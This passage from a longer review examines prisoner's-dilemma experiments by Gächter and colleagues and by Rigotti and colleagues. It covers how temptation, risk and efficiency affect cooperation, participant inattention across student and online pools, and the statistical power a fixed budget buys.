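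Gächter and colleagues suggest that the higher rate of inconsistency on RISK may have contributed to its weak effect among workers. But the weak effect could equally explain the inconsistency. If people do not care about RISK, any switch between two games that differ only in RISK is as likely to go in one direction as in the other.

Students and workers did not differ significantly in how often they were inconsistent, so there is no sign here that the workers who finished the study were less careful than the students. Frequent switching can also have causes other than carelessness. In *The Variability of Conditional Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, Baader (2024) reports that most second movers changed their strategy across eight games. They were less likely to match a partner's cooperation when the gain from defecting was higher, which fits both noisy decisions and stable concerns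 about how the money is divided.

### One game per person

Gächter and colleagues ran a second study in August 2022 to rule out learning and experimenter demand effects. Each worker played one of the eight games, and 1,609 workers completed the study, about 200 per game. The researchers registered the design in advance, and their stated aim was to confirm that temptation reduces cooperation, efficiency increases it and risk has no effect.

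EFF again increased cooperation, by 7 points. RISK again had no detectable effect. The effect of TEMPT disappeared.

This result changed the practical advice. In 2021, before the second study, Gächter and colleagues had concluded that the most effective way to promote cooperation was to limit the temptation to free ride. In their working paper of February 2024, which contains the coefficients and cooperation rates given above, they instead recommend increasing the benefits of mutual cooperation. They published the article in the *European Economic Review* in July 2024. In its abstract, they report the same three experiments and 1,993 participants, but they changed their description of the effect of mutual gains from "the most robust finding" to "a robust finding".

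Low statistical power does not explain the missing TEMPT effect. The planned sample was large enough to detect a 20-point effect in a single pair of games, but among workers in the first study, only the contrast between games 2 and 4 was that large, and the average contrast was about half that size. With 200 people per game, a comparison of one pair would detect an effect of about 10 points only a little more than half the time. However, all eight games together compare about 800 people at each level of TEMPT and would almost certainly detect it. The two worker samples differ in their response to TEMPT by about 10 points, with an interval from 3 to 17, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

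### Why the response to temptation disappeared

One possible explanation is the contrast between games. Gächter and colleagues argue that people notice temptation when they see it change, and that it then appeals to their self-interest. A person who sees only one game has nothing to compare T with. If they are right, playing several games creates or at least enlarges the response to TEMPT.

If participants simply reacted whenever the numbers changed, cooperation in the first study would also have changed with RISK, but it barely did. The explanation has to be that some changes attract more attention than others. This is plausible, since T varied between 600 and 800 while S took small values such as 20 and 90, but neither study measured attention.

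The other possible explanation is noise, and the second study contains striking evidence of it. The software decided at random whether option A or option B was the cooperative one. This made no significant difference among people who played all eight games. Among workers who played one game, cooperation was 31 percentage points lower when the cooperative option was B (roughly 40 percent, compared with 71). The label therefore had more than four times the effect of EFF. Its effect on beliefs was even larger, as workers thought their partner 55 points less likely to cooperate when the cooperative option was B. Many of them evidently chose A and predicted that their partner would too, without much regard to what A meant, although they had passed questions about the payoffs before playing.

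If 31 percent of the workers always chose A and the rest responded to TEMPT like the workers in the first study, the response would shrink from 10.5 points to about 7, which is still outside the second study's interval. Bringing it within the interval would take more noise. Rigotti and colleagues estimated that 60 percent of their Mechanical Turk observations were noisy, and at that rate the response would be about 4 points.

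But noise should weaken the response to every measure in the same proportion. With 60 percent noise, the response to EFF would fall from 5.8 points to about 2, but in the second study it was 7. Sampling error could explain part of this gap, but noise alone is a poor explanation for why only one of the two responses vanished.

In both samples, raising TEMPT also discouraged cooperation more when there was more to gain from cooperating. In the four games with high EFF, it lowered cooperation by 16 points among workers who played all eight games and by 6.5 points among those who played one. In the four games with low EFF, it lowered cooperation by 5.5 points in the first group and raised it by 6 points in the second. The difference in TEMPT's effect between high-EFF and low-EFF games was therefore similar in the two groups, at 10.5 and 12.5 points.

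Temptation may still have mattered in the second study when mutual cooperation was worth a lot. Gächter and colleagues found a weakly significant effect of the normalised gain, g, in the high-EFF games, equivalent to a fall in cooperation of about 5.5 points. The rise in the low-EFF games could be due to chance. Altruism could also explain it if players expected defection. A lone cooperator reduces the pair's combined payoff below the 800 tokens from mutual defection in games 5 and 6, but raises it above that amount in games 7 and 8, where T is higher.

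Another obstacle is that workers were not randomly assigned to play one game or eight. The two samples took part at different times, and workers in the second study were older (38 on average, versus 34), more likely to work full time (83 percent versus 58), and more likely to place themselves on the political right (57 percent versus 37). Pay also differed. Two hundred extra tokens of temptation were worth 80 cents in the second study. In the first, they were worth 2 dollars if that game was drawn for payment and nothing otherwise, or 25 cents on average.

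The two studies therefore do not isolate the effect of playing several games. The label effect casts doubt on the second study as a measure of one-shot behaviour, but the EFF effect persists there, so the data are probably not just noise. The results best fit a combination of the two explanations, in which seeing several games enlarges the response to temptation and inattention hides part of the response that remains. A firmer answer would require randomly assigning participants from one attentive pool to the two designs. Using only each worker's first choice in the first study would keep the pool constant, but with about 60 workers at each level of TEMPT, the standard error would be around 9 points.

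### How well the Rapoport ratio ordered the games

The table lists the eight games in order of their Rapoport ratio. A Spearman rank correlation measures how closely the cooperation rates follow that order, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. The correlation was 0.90 among students (p = 0.002), 0.62 among workers who played all eight games (p = 0.10) and 0.59 among workers who played one (p = 0.12). It was 0.83 across the 15 games of the pilot.

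Eight games are too few to show that the ratio predicts cooperation among students but not among online workers. Approximate 95 percent intervals for the correlations run from about 0.5 to nearly 1 for students and from about −0.2 to 0.9 for each group of workers. Chance could easily produce the difference between 0.90 and 0.62.

Sampling error in the cooperation rates also lowers the correlation. In the one-game study, each rate has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, while the estimated effect of the ratio implies that the true rates have a standard deviation of only about 3.7 points. Even if the true rates followed the order of the ratios perfectly, the observed correlation would typically be around 0.7. The ratios of games 6, 7 and 8 (0.18, 0.16 and 0.13) are too close for a sample of this size to rank the games' cooperation rates reliably.

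Among workers who played all eight games, cooperation follows the ratio almost perfectly within the four high-EFF games and perfectly within the four low-EFF games. Across all eight games, the main exception is game 4, which has a ratio of 0.38 but the lowest cooperation rate, 40 percent. Games 5 and 6 have ratios of only 0.24 and 0.18, yet 50 and 48 percent cooperated. TEMPT is high in game 4 and low in the other two, so for these workers the ratio gives temptation too little weight. Workers who played one game, by contrast, cooperated more in the low-EFF games where the ratio was lower.

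In this design, all four high-EFF games also have higher ratios than all four low-EFF games, so cooperation would correlate substantially with the ratio even if players responded only to EFF. The ratio's success is therefore not separate evidence for it.

Pooling all 24 cooperation rates, Gächter and colleagues estimated that the cooperation rate rises by 0.309 per unit of the ratio, with an interval from 0.081 to 0.536. Near a cooperation rate of 50 percent, this corresponds to about 1.2 on the logit scale. That is nearly three times the 0.44 in the meta-analysis by Yuan and colleagues, which is on the logit scale, and close to the 1.13 that Jin and colleagues found in studies with real partners. Gächter and colleagues describe their estimate as slightly lower than the 0.44, but that compares numbers on different scales.

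## The same games in five participant pools

The one-game study by Gächter and colleagues left it unclear how much of a weak response to payoffs comes from people who never considered them. Rigotti and colleagues measured inattention separately in an experiment where every participant played two prisoner's dilemmas and two other games in which cooperating was best both for the player and for the pair.

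In the first version of their paper, from July 2021, Rigotti and colleagues compared laboratory students, Mechanical Turk workers and Prolific members. In March 2023 they added students on Zoom and the CloudResearch approved list, and revised their estimates of inattention. In a further revision from May 2026, they kept the five pools and ranked them in the same order.

### Two dilemmas and two games without a conflict

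The table gives a player's own earnings in each game.

| Game | Both cooperate | Only the player cooperates | Only the player defects | Both defect | Rapoport ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-ratio dilemma | $21 | $2 | $28 | $8 | 0.50 |
| High-ratio dilemma | $19 | $8 | $22 | $9 | 0.71 |
| First no-conflict game | $17 | $12 | $16 | $10 | – |
| Second no-conflict game | $15 | $16 | $10 | $11 | – |

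Both dilemmas meet the efficiency condition. In the low-ratio game, a player gains 7 dollars by exploiting a cooperator and loses 6 dollars by cooperating with a defector. In the high-ratio game, the gain is 3 dollars and the loss is 1 dollar.

In the altruism model, players cooperate in the low-ratio game only if they value the partner's dollar at a minimum of 30 to 37 cents, depending on what they expect the partner to do. In the high-ratio game, the minimum is only 8 to 27 cents. Anyone who cooperates in the low-ratio game should therefore also cooperate in the high-ratio game, whatever they expect the partner to do, while some less altruistic people should cooperate only in the high-ratio game.

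From the low-ratio game to the high-ratio game, TEMPT falls from 0.25 to 0.14 and RISK from 0.75 to 0.11, which should encourage cooperation. But the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection also falls, from 13 dollars per player to 10, and this lowers EFF from 0.62 to 0.53, which should discourage cooperation.

The expected response therefore depends on which features people care about. The curve fitted to the Santa Barbara data predicts a rise of 17 percentage points. The coefficients for the Nottingham students who played eight games imply a rise of about 8 points, but 6 of those come from RISK, whose effect was not statistically significant. If RISK has no effect, the implied rise is about 2 points. If a pool barely responds to this change, its members could be insensitive to payoffs, or they could care mainly about the gain from mutual cooperation.

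In the no-conflict games, cooperating earns the player more whatever the partner does, and it raises the pair's total. In the first of these games, if the partner cooperates, cooperating earns the player $17 instead of $16 and raises the total from $28 to $34. If the partner defects, cooperating earns $12 instead of $10 and raises the total from $20 to $28. Selfish players and players who care about the total should both cooperate, so Rigotti and colleagues treat defection in these games as a sign that someone did not understand or consider the payoffs.

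Participants saw the four games in random order, with the options labelled A and B. A was the cooperative option for about two thirds of each sample and B for the rest, but the games were otherwise identical. This reversal makes it possible to detect people who always take the first option, because they appear to understand both no-conflict games when cooperation comes first but get both wrong when it comes second.

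### Recruitment, pay and screening

Rigotti and colleagues planned to spend 1,500 dollars on each pool. The laboratory sessions came first and cost just over 1,600 dollars, so the researchers spent about the same on each of the other pools.

| Pool | Participants | Fixed pay | Chance of payment for one of the games | Cost per participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory students | 74 | $6.00 | Certain | $22.08 |
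| Zoom students | 74 | $6.00 | Certain | $21.75 |
| Mechanical Turk | 548 | $1.00 | 1 in 10 | $3.01 |
| CloudResearch approved list | 541 | $1.00 | 1 in 10 | $3.23 |
| Prolific | 385 | $1.60 | 1 in 10 | $4.36 |

The students came from the University of Pittsburgh. The online participants lived in the United States and had approval ratings of at least 95 percent for earlier work. The costs include platform fees, payments to people who failed the screening, and show-up fees for students turned away from full sessions, but not the cost of building or running a laboratory.

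All participants faced the same dollar amounts in the games, but online participants were much less likely to receive them. Each online participant was assigned a digit from 0 to 9 and earned money from a game only if that digit matched one in that evening's Pennsylvania state lottery. Two more lottery digits determined which game counted. The $7 gain from exploiting a cooperator in the low-ratio game was therefore worth an average of $1.75 to a student and 17.5 cents to an online participant. Online participants still earned about as much per hour as students, or more, because they finished much faster. Hourly earnings averaged $31 to $32 in both student samples and on Mechanical Turk, $38 on CloudResearch and $40 on Prolific.

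Before playing, participants answered questions about an example table, such as what the partner would earn if the participant chose A and the partner chose B. Students could not continue until they had answered correctly, and those in the laboratory could ask for help. Online participants who answered incorrectly had to leave the study. Because the laboratory sample includes students who needed a second attempt, the online pools should look more attentive relative to the students than they really are.

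The samples also date from different times, which may explain some of the differences between pools. The laboratory sessions took place just before the COVID-19 pandemic, and the Prolific instructions refer to a lottery draw on 9 March 2021.

### From mistakes to inattentive participants

The first column of figures below gives the share of each sample that defected in at least one no-conflict game. Rigotti and colleagues used these mistakes to estimate the shares of three types of participant, shown in the other columns.

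| Pool | At least one mistake | Attentive | Choose at random | Take the first option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory students | 10.8% | 85.6% | 14.4% | 0% |
| Zoom students | 16.2% | 78.4% | 21.6% | 0% |
| Mechanical Turk | 36.9% | 44.5% | 44.7% | 10.7% |
| CloudResearch approved list | 12.0% | 84.0% | 16.0% | 0% |
| Prolific | 12.2% | 82.5% | 15.3% | 2.2% |

The estimates come from a mixture model, which assumes that a sample consists of a few types of people and finds the shares that best fit their choices. Attentive people cooperate in both no-conflict games. People who choose at random cooperate in both a quarter of the time. People who take the first option cooperate in both when cooperation comes first and in neither when it comes second. The share of participants who make no mistake should therefore be

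attentive + random/4 + first-option

when cooperation comes first, and

attentive + random/4

when it comes second. In the laboratory sample, the estimated first-option share is zero, so both formulas give

0.856 + 0.144/4 = 0.892.

This matches the 89.2 percent of laboratory students who made no mistake. The share of inattentive people (14.4 percent) is larger than the share who made a mistake (10.8 percent) because a quarter of people who choose at random get both games right.

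On Mechanical Turk, 32 percent of workers made a mistake when cooperation was listed first and 48 percent when it was listed second. Listing defection first lowered the cooperation rate by about 14 percentage points in each of the four games, according to the 2021 version. This effect is in the same direction as the 31-point label effect in the one-game study by Gächter and colleagues, but smaller.

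The order also seemed to matter on Zoom, where the published shares correspond to mistakes by 5 of 50 students when cooperation came first and 7 of 24 when it came second (p = 0.04). These numbers are very small, and if two fewer students in the second group had made mistakes, chance could easily have produced the difference. The Zoom students also tended to make one mistake, not two, so the model attributes their errors to random choice rather than to a habit of taking the first option.

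In 2021, Rigotti and colleagues estimated that 59 percent of the Mechanical Turk workers and 19.5 percent of the Prolific members were inattentive. In the 2023 version, the estimates are 55 and 17.5 percent, although the numbers of participants and the shares making mistakes did not change. The newer estimates fit better. Using them, the model predicts that 63 percent of the Mechanical Turk workers would make no mistake, which is the observed rate, compared with 59 percent using the 2021 estimates.

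The laboratory estimate is quite uncertain because it rests on 8 students who made a mistake. Its standard error is about 5 points, so the true share of inattentive students could be anywhere from 5 to 24 percent. The laboratory, CloudResearch and Prolific samples are therefore indistinguishable on this measure, and only Mechanical Turk is clearly different.

Some apparent mistakes may have been deliberate choices by competitive players, but competitiveness can explain only a small part of the mistakes. In the first no-conflict game, a player who defects against a cooperator earns 1 dollar less than by cooperating but finishes 4 dollars ahead of the partner. In the second game, a lone defector finishes 6 dollars behind, so competitive players have no such reason to defect. On Prolific, 9 percent defected in the first game and 6 percent in the second, while on CloudResearch about 7 percent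 defected in both.

CloudResearch also told Rigotti and colleagues which of their 548 Mechanical Turk workers were on its approved list. The model classified 19 percent of the 162 approved workers as inattentive, close to the 16 percent in the sample recruited directly from the list. The figure for the other 386 workers must then be around 70 percent. The list evidently selects attentive workers from a mostly inattentive pool.

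### How cooperation changed between the two dilemmas

In both student samples, cooperation was 12.2 percentage points higher in the high-ratio dilemma than in the low-ratio one. The difference was 7.4 points on CloudResearch and 1 point on Prolific. On Mechanical Turk, cooperation was slightly lower in the high-ratio dilemma.

Because everyone played both dilemmas, the precision of these figures depends on how many people chose differently in the two games. Rigotti and colleagues report the share of participants whose choices agree with the order of the Rapoport ratios, meaning everyone except those who cooperated only in the low-ratio game. In the laboratory, this share was 90.5 percent, so 9.5 percent cooperated only in the low-ratio game. Cooperation was 12.2 points higher in the high-ratio game, so 21.6 percent must have cooperated only in that game.

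If a is the share who cooperated only in the high-ratio game, b the share who cooperated only in the low-ratio game and n the number of participants, the payoff response is a − b and its standard error is

√{[a + b − (a − b)²]/n}.

For the laboratory, this is √{[0.216 + 0.095 − 0.122²]/74} = 0.063, or 6.3 percentage points. The table's figures for the other pools use the same method.

| Pool | Cooperated only in the high-ratio game | Cooperated only in the low-ratio game | Payoff response | 95 percent interval |
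|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory students | 21.6% | 9.5% | +12.2 | 0 to +25 |
| Zoom students | 20.3% | 8.1% | +12.2 | 0 to +24 |
| CloudResearch approved list | 15.7% | 8.3% | +7.4 | +3 to +11 |
| Prolific | 12.5% | 11.4% | +1.0 | −4 to +6 |

Rigotti and colleagues show the Mechanical Turk rates only in a graph. They report that 17 percent of the workers cooperated only in the low-ratio game and that the overall fall in cooperation was not significant in a two-tailed test. These two facts imply a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points and a fall of less than 5 percentage points.

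The student results are less certain than the identical figures of 12.2 points suggest. In the laboratory, 16 students switched in the expected direction and 7 in the opposite one. On Zoom, the numbers were 15 and 6. Rigotti and colleagues call both responses significant based on one-tailed tests, but exact two-tailed tests give p-values of 0.09 and 0.08. When the two samples are combined, 31 students switched as expected and 13 did the opposite (p = 0.01), and the interval for the response is 4 to 21 points. Students at Pittsburgh almost certainly responded to the payoffs, but their response could have been much weaker or stronger than 12 points.

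In both the Prolific sample and the sample from the CloudResearch list, 24 percent of participants cooperated in exactly one of the two dilemmas. On CloudResearch, 85 of these participants switched in the expected direction and 45 in the opposite one, compared with 48 and 44 on Prolific. The lack of an overall response on Prolific therefore doesn't mean that everyone there ignored the difference between the games.

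Random choice accounts for only about 4 of the 11.4 points of switching in the unexpected direction, since the 15 percent of Prolific members who chose at random would switch that way a quarter of the time. The altruism model cannot explain the rest, because anyone altruistic enough to cooperate in the low-ratio game should also cooperate in the high-ratio game. People who care most about the gain from mutual cooperation could have switched this way deliberately, because that gain is 3 dollars larger in the low-ratio game.

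Inattention also explains very little of the gap between Prolific and the students. The students' response was 12.2 points, and 82 percent of them were attentive on average. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a response of about 15 points for attentive students. If attentive people on Prolific had responded as strongly, the response in the whole sample would have been about 12 points, not 1. The same calculation gives 7 points for Mechanical Turk, so inattention should have halved the response there, but it cannot explain why cooperation fell.

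### Comparing the pools with one another

In the 2023 version, Rigotti and colleagues tested each pool's response against zero and against the 17-point prediction. A significant response in one pool and an insignificant one in another does not necessarily mean that the pools differ, because the difference has its own sampling error. The next table compares the pools directly. The standard error of each difference is the square root of the sum of the two responses' squared standard errors.

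| Comparison | Difference in payoff response | Standard error | Difference in standard errors | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory students and Prolific | 11.1 points | 6.8 | 1.6 | 0.10 |
| All students and Prolific | 11.1 points | 5.0 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| All students and CloudResearch | 4.8 points | 4.8 | 1.0 | 0.32 |
| CloudResearch and Prolific | 6.4 points | 3.2 | 2.0 | 0.05 |

The laboratory sample alone is too small to show that students responded more strongly than Prolific members. Adding the Zoom students gives moderately strong evidence, but the interval for the difference runs from 1 to 21 points. The students also responded more strongly than the Mechanical Turk workers, by over 12 points (standard error about 5).

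There is no clear evidence that people on the CloudResearch list responded less to payoffs than students did. The evidence that they responded more than Prolific members is nearly as strong as the evidence that students did. The CloudResearch panel thus resembled the students at least roughly, while the Prolific panel did not, although both panels were about equally attentive. These results do not support a simple division between students who respond to payoffs and online participants who do not.

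The comparisons with the 17-point prediction look more decisive, with p-values below 0.001 for CloudResearch, Prolific and Mechanical Turk. These tests treat the prediction as exact, although it comes from a curve fitted to 348 choices. Allowing for the uncertainty in that curve raises the p-value for CloudResearch to about 0.01, while Prolific's stays below 0.001.

The Nottingham students provide a lower benchmark, because their response to the ratio implies a rise of 8 points between these two dilemmas. The CloudResearch response of 7.4 points is close to this, while the Prolific response is still about 2.4 standard errors below it. Whether CloudResearch participants responded weakly therefore depends on which student group is used for comparison, but Prolific participants responded less than both groups.

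Comparing the same pools by average cooperation gives a different result. For the students, the published choice patterns give a range of possible cooperation rates rather than exact values.

| Pool | Low-ratio dilemma | High-ratio dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| All students | 40–49% | 52–61% |
| CloudResearch approved list | 56% | 63% |
| Prolific | 57% | 58% |

In the low-ratio game, both online panels cooperated at least 6 points more than the students. In the high-ratio game, Prolific members cooperated about as much as the students. Their weak response therefore comes from unusually high cooperation when defecting pays well. A researcher who used only the high-ratio game might have concluded that students and Prolific members behave alike.

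Part of the reason is that more people online cooperated whatever the payoffs were, and better payoffs cannot make these people cooperate more. In the CloudResearch sample, 45 percent cooperated in all four games, as did 42 percent of the Prolific sample and 31 percent of the students. This does not explain why the two online panels responded differently to the payoffs, since the proportion was similar in both.

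### What a fixed budget can detect

Rigotti and colleagues mainly wanted to know where a researcher with a fixed budget should recruit. They compared the pools by statistical power, the probability that a study finds a significant effect when a real effect of a given size exists. Cheaper participants raise power because the researcher can afford more of them, but inattentive participants lower it by making the effect smaller.

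The test in the 2021 version by Rigotti and colleagues compares the cooperation rates P₁ and P₂ in the two dilemmas, with N participants in each:

T = √N × (P₂ − P₁) / √{(P₁ + P₂) × [1 − (P₁ + P₂)/2]}.

The result is significant at the 5 percent level in a one-tailed test if T exceeds 1.64. The formula in the 2023 version appears to be a misprint. It gives values exactly twice as large, so using it would make far too many results count as significant.

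Take the laboratory with a budget of 1,650 dollars. At $22.08 each, the money pays for 74 students. The Santa Barbara curve predicts that attentive students will cooperate at rates of 48.1 and 65.3 percent. If 14.4 percent of the sample choose at random, the expected rates become

0.144 × 0.5 + 0.856 × 0.481 = 0.484 and

0.144 × 0.5 + 0.856 × 0.653 = 0.631.

The difference shrinks from 17.2 points to 14.7, and the formula gives

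T = √74 × 0.147/0.702 = 1.80.

This is the typical value of T, which varies by chance from study to study with a standard deviation of about 1. T will exceed 1.64 about 56 percent of the time, so the power is about 56 percent.

In 2021, Rigotti and colleagues reported 75.3 percent for this case, 88 percent for Mechanical Turk and 99.7 percent for Prolific. With the same costs and estimates of inattention, their formula gives 56, 75 and 99 percent. The budgets they listed for a power of 90 percent are too low. They listed 2,940 dollars for the laboratory, 1,830 for Mechanical Turk and 660 for Prolific, but the formula gives about 4,300, 2,600 and 960. The errors don't change the order of the three pools, but a researcher who relied on the published figures would plan a study that was much too small.

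The table gives power for all five pools, recalculated with the 2023 estimates of inattention. The third column shows power if attentive people in every pool respond as the Santa Barbara curve predicts. The last column shows power if each pool's true response equals the one measured in the experiment.

| Pool | Participants for $1,650 | Power if attentive people follow the curve | Power at the observed response |
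|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory students | 74 | 56% | 43% |
| Zoom students | 75 | 51% | 44% |
| Mechanical Turk | 548 | 81% | Below 5% |
| CloudResearch approved list | 510 | Over 99% | 78% |
| Prolific | 378 | 99% | 9% |

If the pools differed only in attentiveness, even Mechanical Turk would be a better choice than the laboratory. Only 44.5 percent of Mechanical Turk workers are attentive, which shrinks the effect to less than half its full size, so detecting it takes about five times as many people as it would if everyone were attentive. In the laboratory, it takes about 1.4 times as many. A researcher therefore needs nearly four workers to replace one student, but can hire seven for what one student costs.

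The observed responses reverse this ranking for two of the online pools. CloudResearch remains the best choice because its large sample more than offsets its smaller response. The student samples come next, followed by Prolific and Mechanical Turk. Rigotti and colleagues reached the same ranking and concluded that laboratory studies are still worth their cost when the expected effect is subtle.

This second ranking is much less certain than the first, because it depends on responses that the experiment measured imprecisely. The laboratory's power would be only about 12 percent if the students' true response were 4 points, the bottom of its interval, but over 80 percent if it were 21 points.

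For a given budget, power depends almost entirely on the payoff response divided by the square root of the cost per participant. A laboratory student costs about five times as much as a Prolific member, so Prolific at least matches the laboratory if its members respond at least 44 percent as strongly as students, or by about 5.4 points if the students' response is 12.2. The interval for Prolific extends to 6 points, so it could match the laboratory. Allowing for uncertainty in both responses, the laboratory's advantage over Prolific is only about 1.4 standard errors, and CloudResearch's advantage over the laboratory is about 1.0.

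All of these power figures are calculated as if different people had played the two dilemmas. Rigotti and colleagues did this for simplicity, but it ignores information when the same people play both games. A paired test, which compares each person's two choices, would raise the power at the observed response to 61 percent in the laboratory, 65 percent on Zoom and 96 percent on CloudResearch. On Prolific, the power would reach only 11 percent because the response there is just 1 point.

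## Larger payoff differences on Prolific and CloudResearch

Prolific members barely responded to the modest change in payoffs between the two original dilemmas. To test whether a larger change would matter, Rigotti and colleagues recruited 125 new participants on Prolific and 165 from the CloudResearch approved list. They kept the four original games and added two prisoner's dilemmas with much weaker incentives to cooperate, so each participant made six choices. No students played the new games. The cooperative option came first for everyone. The 2021 version of the paper included the Prolific results, and the 2023 version added the CloudResearch sample.

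### Two harsher dilemmas

The table lists the payoffs in dollars for all four dilemmas, and then a pair's combined earnings when both players, one player or neither cooperates.

| Rapoport ratio | T | R | P | S | TEMPT | RISK | EFF | Both | One | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (new) | 25 | 14 | 13 | 5 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.07 | $28 | $30 | $26 |
| 0.25 (new) | 27 | 18 | 12 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.33 | $36 | $30 | $24 |
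| 0.50 | 28 | 21 | 8 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.62 | $42 | $30 | $16 |
| 0.71 | 22 | 19 | 9 | 8 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.53 | $38 | $30 | $18 |

In the 0.05 game, mutual cooperation earns each player only 1 dollar more than mutual defection. A player earns 11 dollars more by defecting than by cooperating if the other player cooperates, and 8 dollars more if the other player defects. The game also fails the efficiency condition, because two cooperators earn 28 dollars in total, while a cooperator and a defector earn 30.

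The altruism model predicts that cooperation will follow the order of the ratios. In this model, players cooperate only if they value a dollar for their partner at or above a certain threshold. In the 0.05 game, the threshold is between 67 cents and $1.22, depending on what they expect the partner to do. It is 60 cents in the 0.25 game and much lower in the two original games. The ranges for the four games do not overlap, so the predicted order is the same whatever people expect of each other.

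### Cooperation in the four games

The last column gives the prediction from the curve fitted to the Santa Barbara students.

| Rapoport ratio | Prolific | CloudResearch | Santa Barbara curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 32.0% | 33.9% | 17% |
| 0.25 | 32.8% | 40.6% | 29% |
| 0.50 | 48.8% | 48.5% | 48% |
| 0.71 | 58.4% | 60.0% | 65% |

Cooperation rose by 26 percentage points from the lowest ratio to the highest on each of Prolific and CloudResearch (p < 0.001). Cooperation rates also followed the expected order across the games, although on Prolific only one more person cooperated in the 0.25 game than in the 0.05 game.

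The next table gives more detail by showing individuals' choices. Its first six rows cover people who made no mistake in the two no-conflict games, where cooperating was best for everyone.

| Dilemmas in which the person cooperated | Prolific | CloudResearch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 26% |
| Only 0.71 | 12% | 12% |
| 0.50 and 0.71 | 9% | 7% |
| 0.25, 0.50 and 0.71 | 7% | 6% |
| All four | 18% | 25% |
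| Any other combination | 14% | 16% |
| Made a mistake in a no-conflict game | 13% | 7% |

Only people who changed their choice at least once can show whether cooperation follows the order of the ratios, because always or never cooperating fits that order automatically. Among those who also made no mistakes in the no-conflict games, 66 percent on Prolific and 62 percent on CloudResearch switched exactly once, from defection to cooperation, as the ratio rose. If they had tossed a coin for each dilemma, 21 percent would have done so.

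Many people who seemed to cooperate unconditionally also defected in at least one of the harsher games. On Prolific, 44 people cooperated in both original dilemmas and both no-conflict games, but only 22 of them also cooperated in both harsher games. On CloudResearch, the number fell from 66 to 42. The original dilemmas could not reveal this sensitivity to payoffs because both offered a large gain from mutual cooperation.

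### Half as strong as which students?

The Santa Barbara curve predicts that cooperation rises by 48 points between ratios of 0.05 and 0.71. The observed rise was 55 percent of that on Prolific and 54 percent on CloudResearch, so Rigotti and colleagues concluded that online participants responded about half as strongly as the laboratory literature implies.

Most of the shortfall comes from the 0.05 game, where cooperation was 15 points above the curve on Prolific and 17 points above it on CloudResearch. In the 0.71 game, it was 7 and 5 points below the curve, respectively. The prediction of 17 percent for the 0.05 game is an extrapolation, because the lowest ratio tested in Santa Barbara was 0.167. Students might cooperate more often than that. If their cooperation never fell below the 23 percent observed at that ratio, the expected rise would be 42 points, and the online response would be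 62 percent of it.

Excluding the 0.05 game reduces the shortfall from the curve's prediction more on Prolific than on CloudResearch. The curve predicts that cooperation will rise by 37 points between ratios of 0.25 and 0.71. It rose by 26 points on Prolific, or 70 percent of the prediction, and by 19 points on CloudResearch, or 53 percent. The rise for the two panels combined was 60 percent of the prediction. Including the 0.05 game therefore makes the shortfall somewhat larger, but cooperation still rises less than predicted without it.

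The online response was about half as strong as that of the Santa Barbara students, but with sampling error it could be somewhere between a third and four fifths as strong. The predicted response of 48 points has a 95 percent interval of roughly 32 to 61, assuming the curve keeps its shape outside the observed range. The two panels' combined response of 26 points has an interval of about 18 to 34.

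The choice of student sample for comparison matters even more. Gächter and colleagues estimated that cooperation among Nottingham students who played eight games rose by 0.382 per unit of the Rapoport ratio, or 25 percentage points over the range from 0.05 to 0.71. Their laboratory pilot gave an estimate of 0.442, or 29 points over the same range. The 26-point rise online is ordinary by comparison.

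The Nottingham pilot is arguably a better benchmark than the Santa Barbara experiment. Its 15 games had ratios from 0.02 to 0.88, so comparing it with the online panels requires no extrapolation. Its participants, like those online, also each played many games, whereas each Santa Barbara student played only one. The online panels responded to payoffs more like the Chapman University students than the Santa Barbara students. Fitting a logit curve to the four online cooperation rates gives a coefficient of about 1.8 for Prolific and 1.6 for CloudResearch, compared with 1.8 for Chapman and 3.3 for Santa Barbara.

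"Half as strong" therefore fairly describes the gap between the online panels and one unusually responsive group of students, but it is not an estimate of the difference between online participants and students in general. A direct estimate would require both groups to play the same six games, and the Pittsburgh students played only the original four.

### What a larger contrast costs to detect

A large payoff difference makes the online response cheap to detect, even if it is weaker than in the laboratory. In the 2021 version, Rigotti and colleagues calculated that detecting the difference between the 0.05 and 0.71 games with 95 percent power would cost 379 dollars on Prolific and 484 dollars in the laboratory. These figures, like their other published budgets, do not match their formula, which gives about 340 and 690 dollars. The formula gives about 260 dollars for CloudResearch, based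 on the response and costs they later reported for that platform.

The laboratory figure assumes that attentive students respond as strongly as the Santa Barbara curve predicts. If students' cooperation rose by only 25 points, as the estimate from the eight Nottingham games implies, the laboratory study would cost about 1,800 dollars. A researcher who only wants to know whether cooperation rises with the ratio should therefore use very different games and recruit online. Measuring the difference between similar games is much harder, as the original Prolific sample showed.

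### A different result in the original pair

Participants in the new samples also played the two original dilemmas, which makes the follow-up a partial replication. On Prolific, cooperation was 9.6 points higher in the 0.71 game than in the 0.50 game, compared with about 1 point higher in the first Prolific sample. On CloudResearch, the difference was 11.5 points, compared with 7.4 in the first CloudResearch sample.

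The two Prolific results differ by roughly 1.7 standard errors (p ≈ 0.1), so chance is a reasonable explanation. If the difference is due to chance, the best estimate combines both samples. The response is about 3 points (interval −1 to 7) for all 510 Prolific participants and about 8 points (interval 5 to 12) for all 706 participants from the CloudResearch list.

Combining the samples also weakens the evidence that Prolific members respond less than students. The difference between Prolific and the two groups of Pittsburgh students falls from 11 points to 9, and the p-value rises from 0.03 to 0.06. The difference between CloudResearch and Prolific falls from 6 points to 5 (p ≈ 0.07). Both differences may be real, but neither is firmly established.

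The other possible reason is the presence of the harsher games. Cooperation hardly changed in the 0.71 game, but in the 0.50 game it fell from 57 to 49 percent on Prolific and from 56 to 48 percent on CloudResearch. Neither fall is statistically significant alone, but the p-value for the two panels combined is about 0.03.

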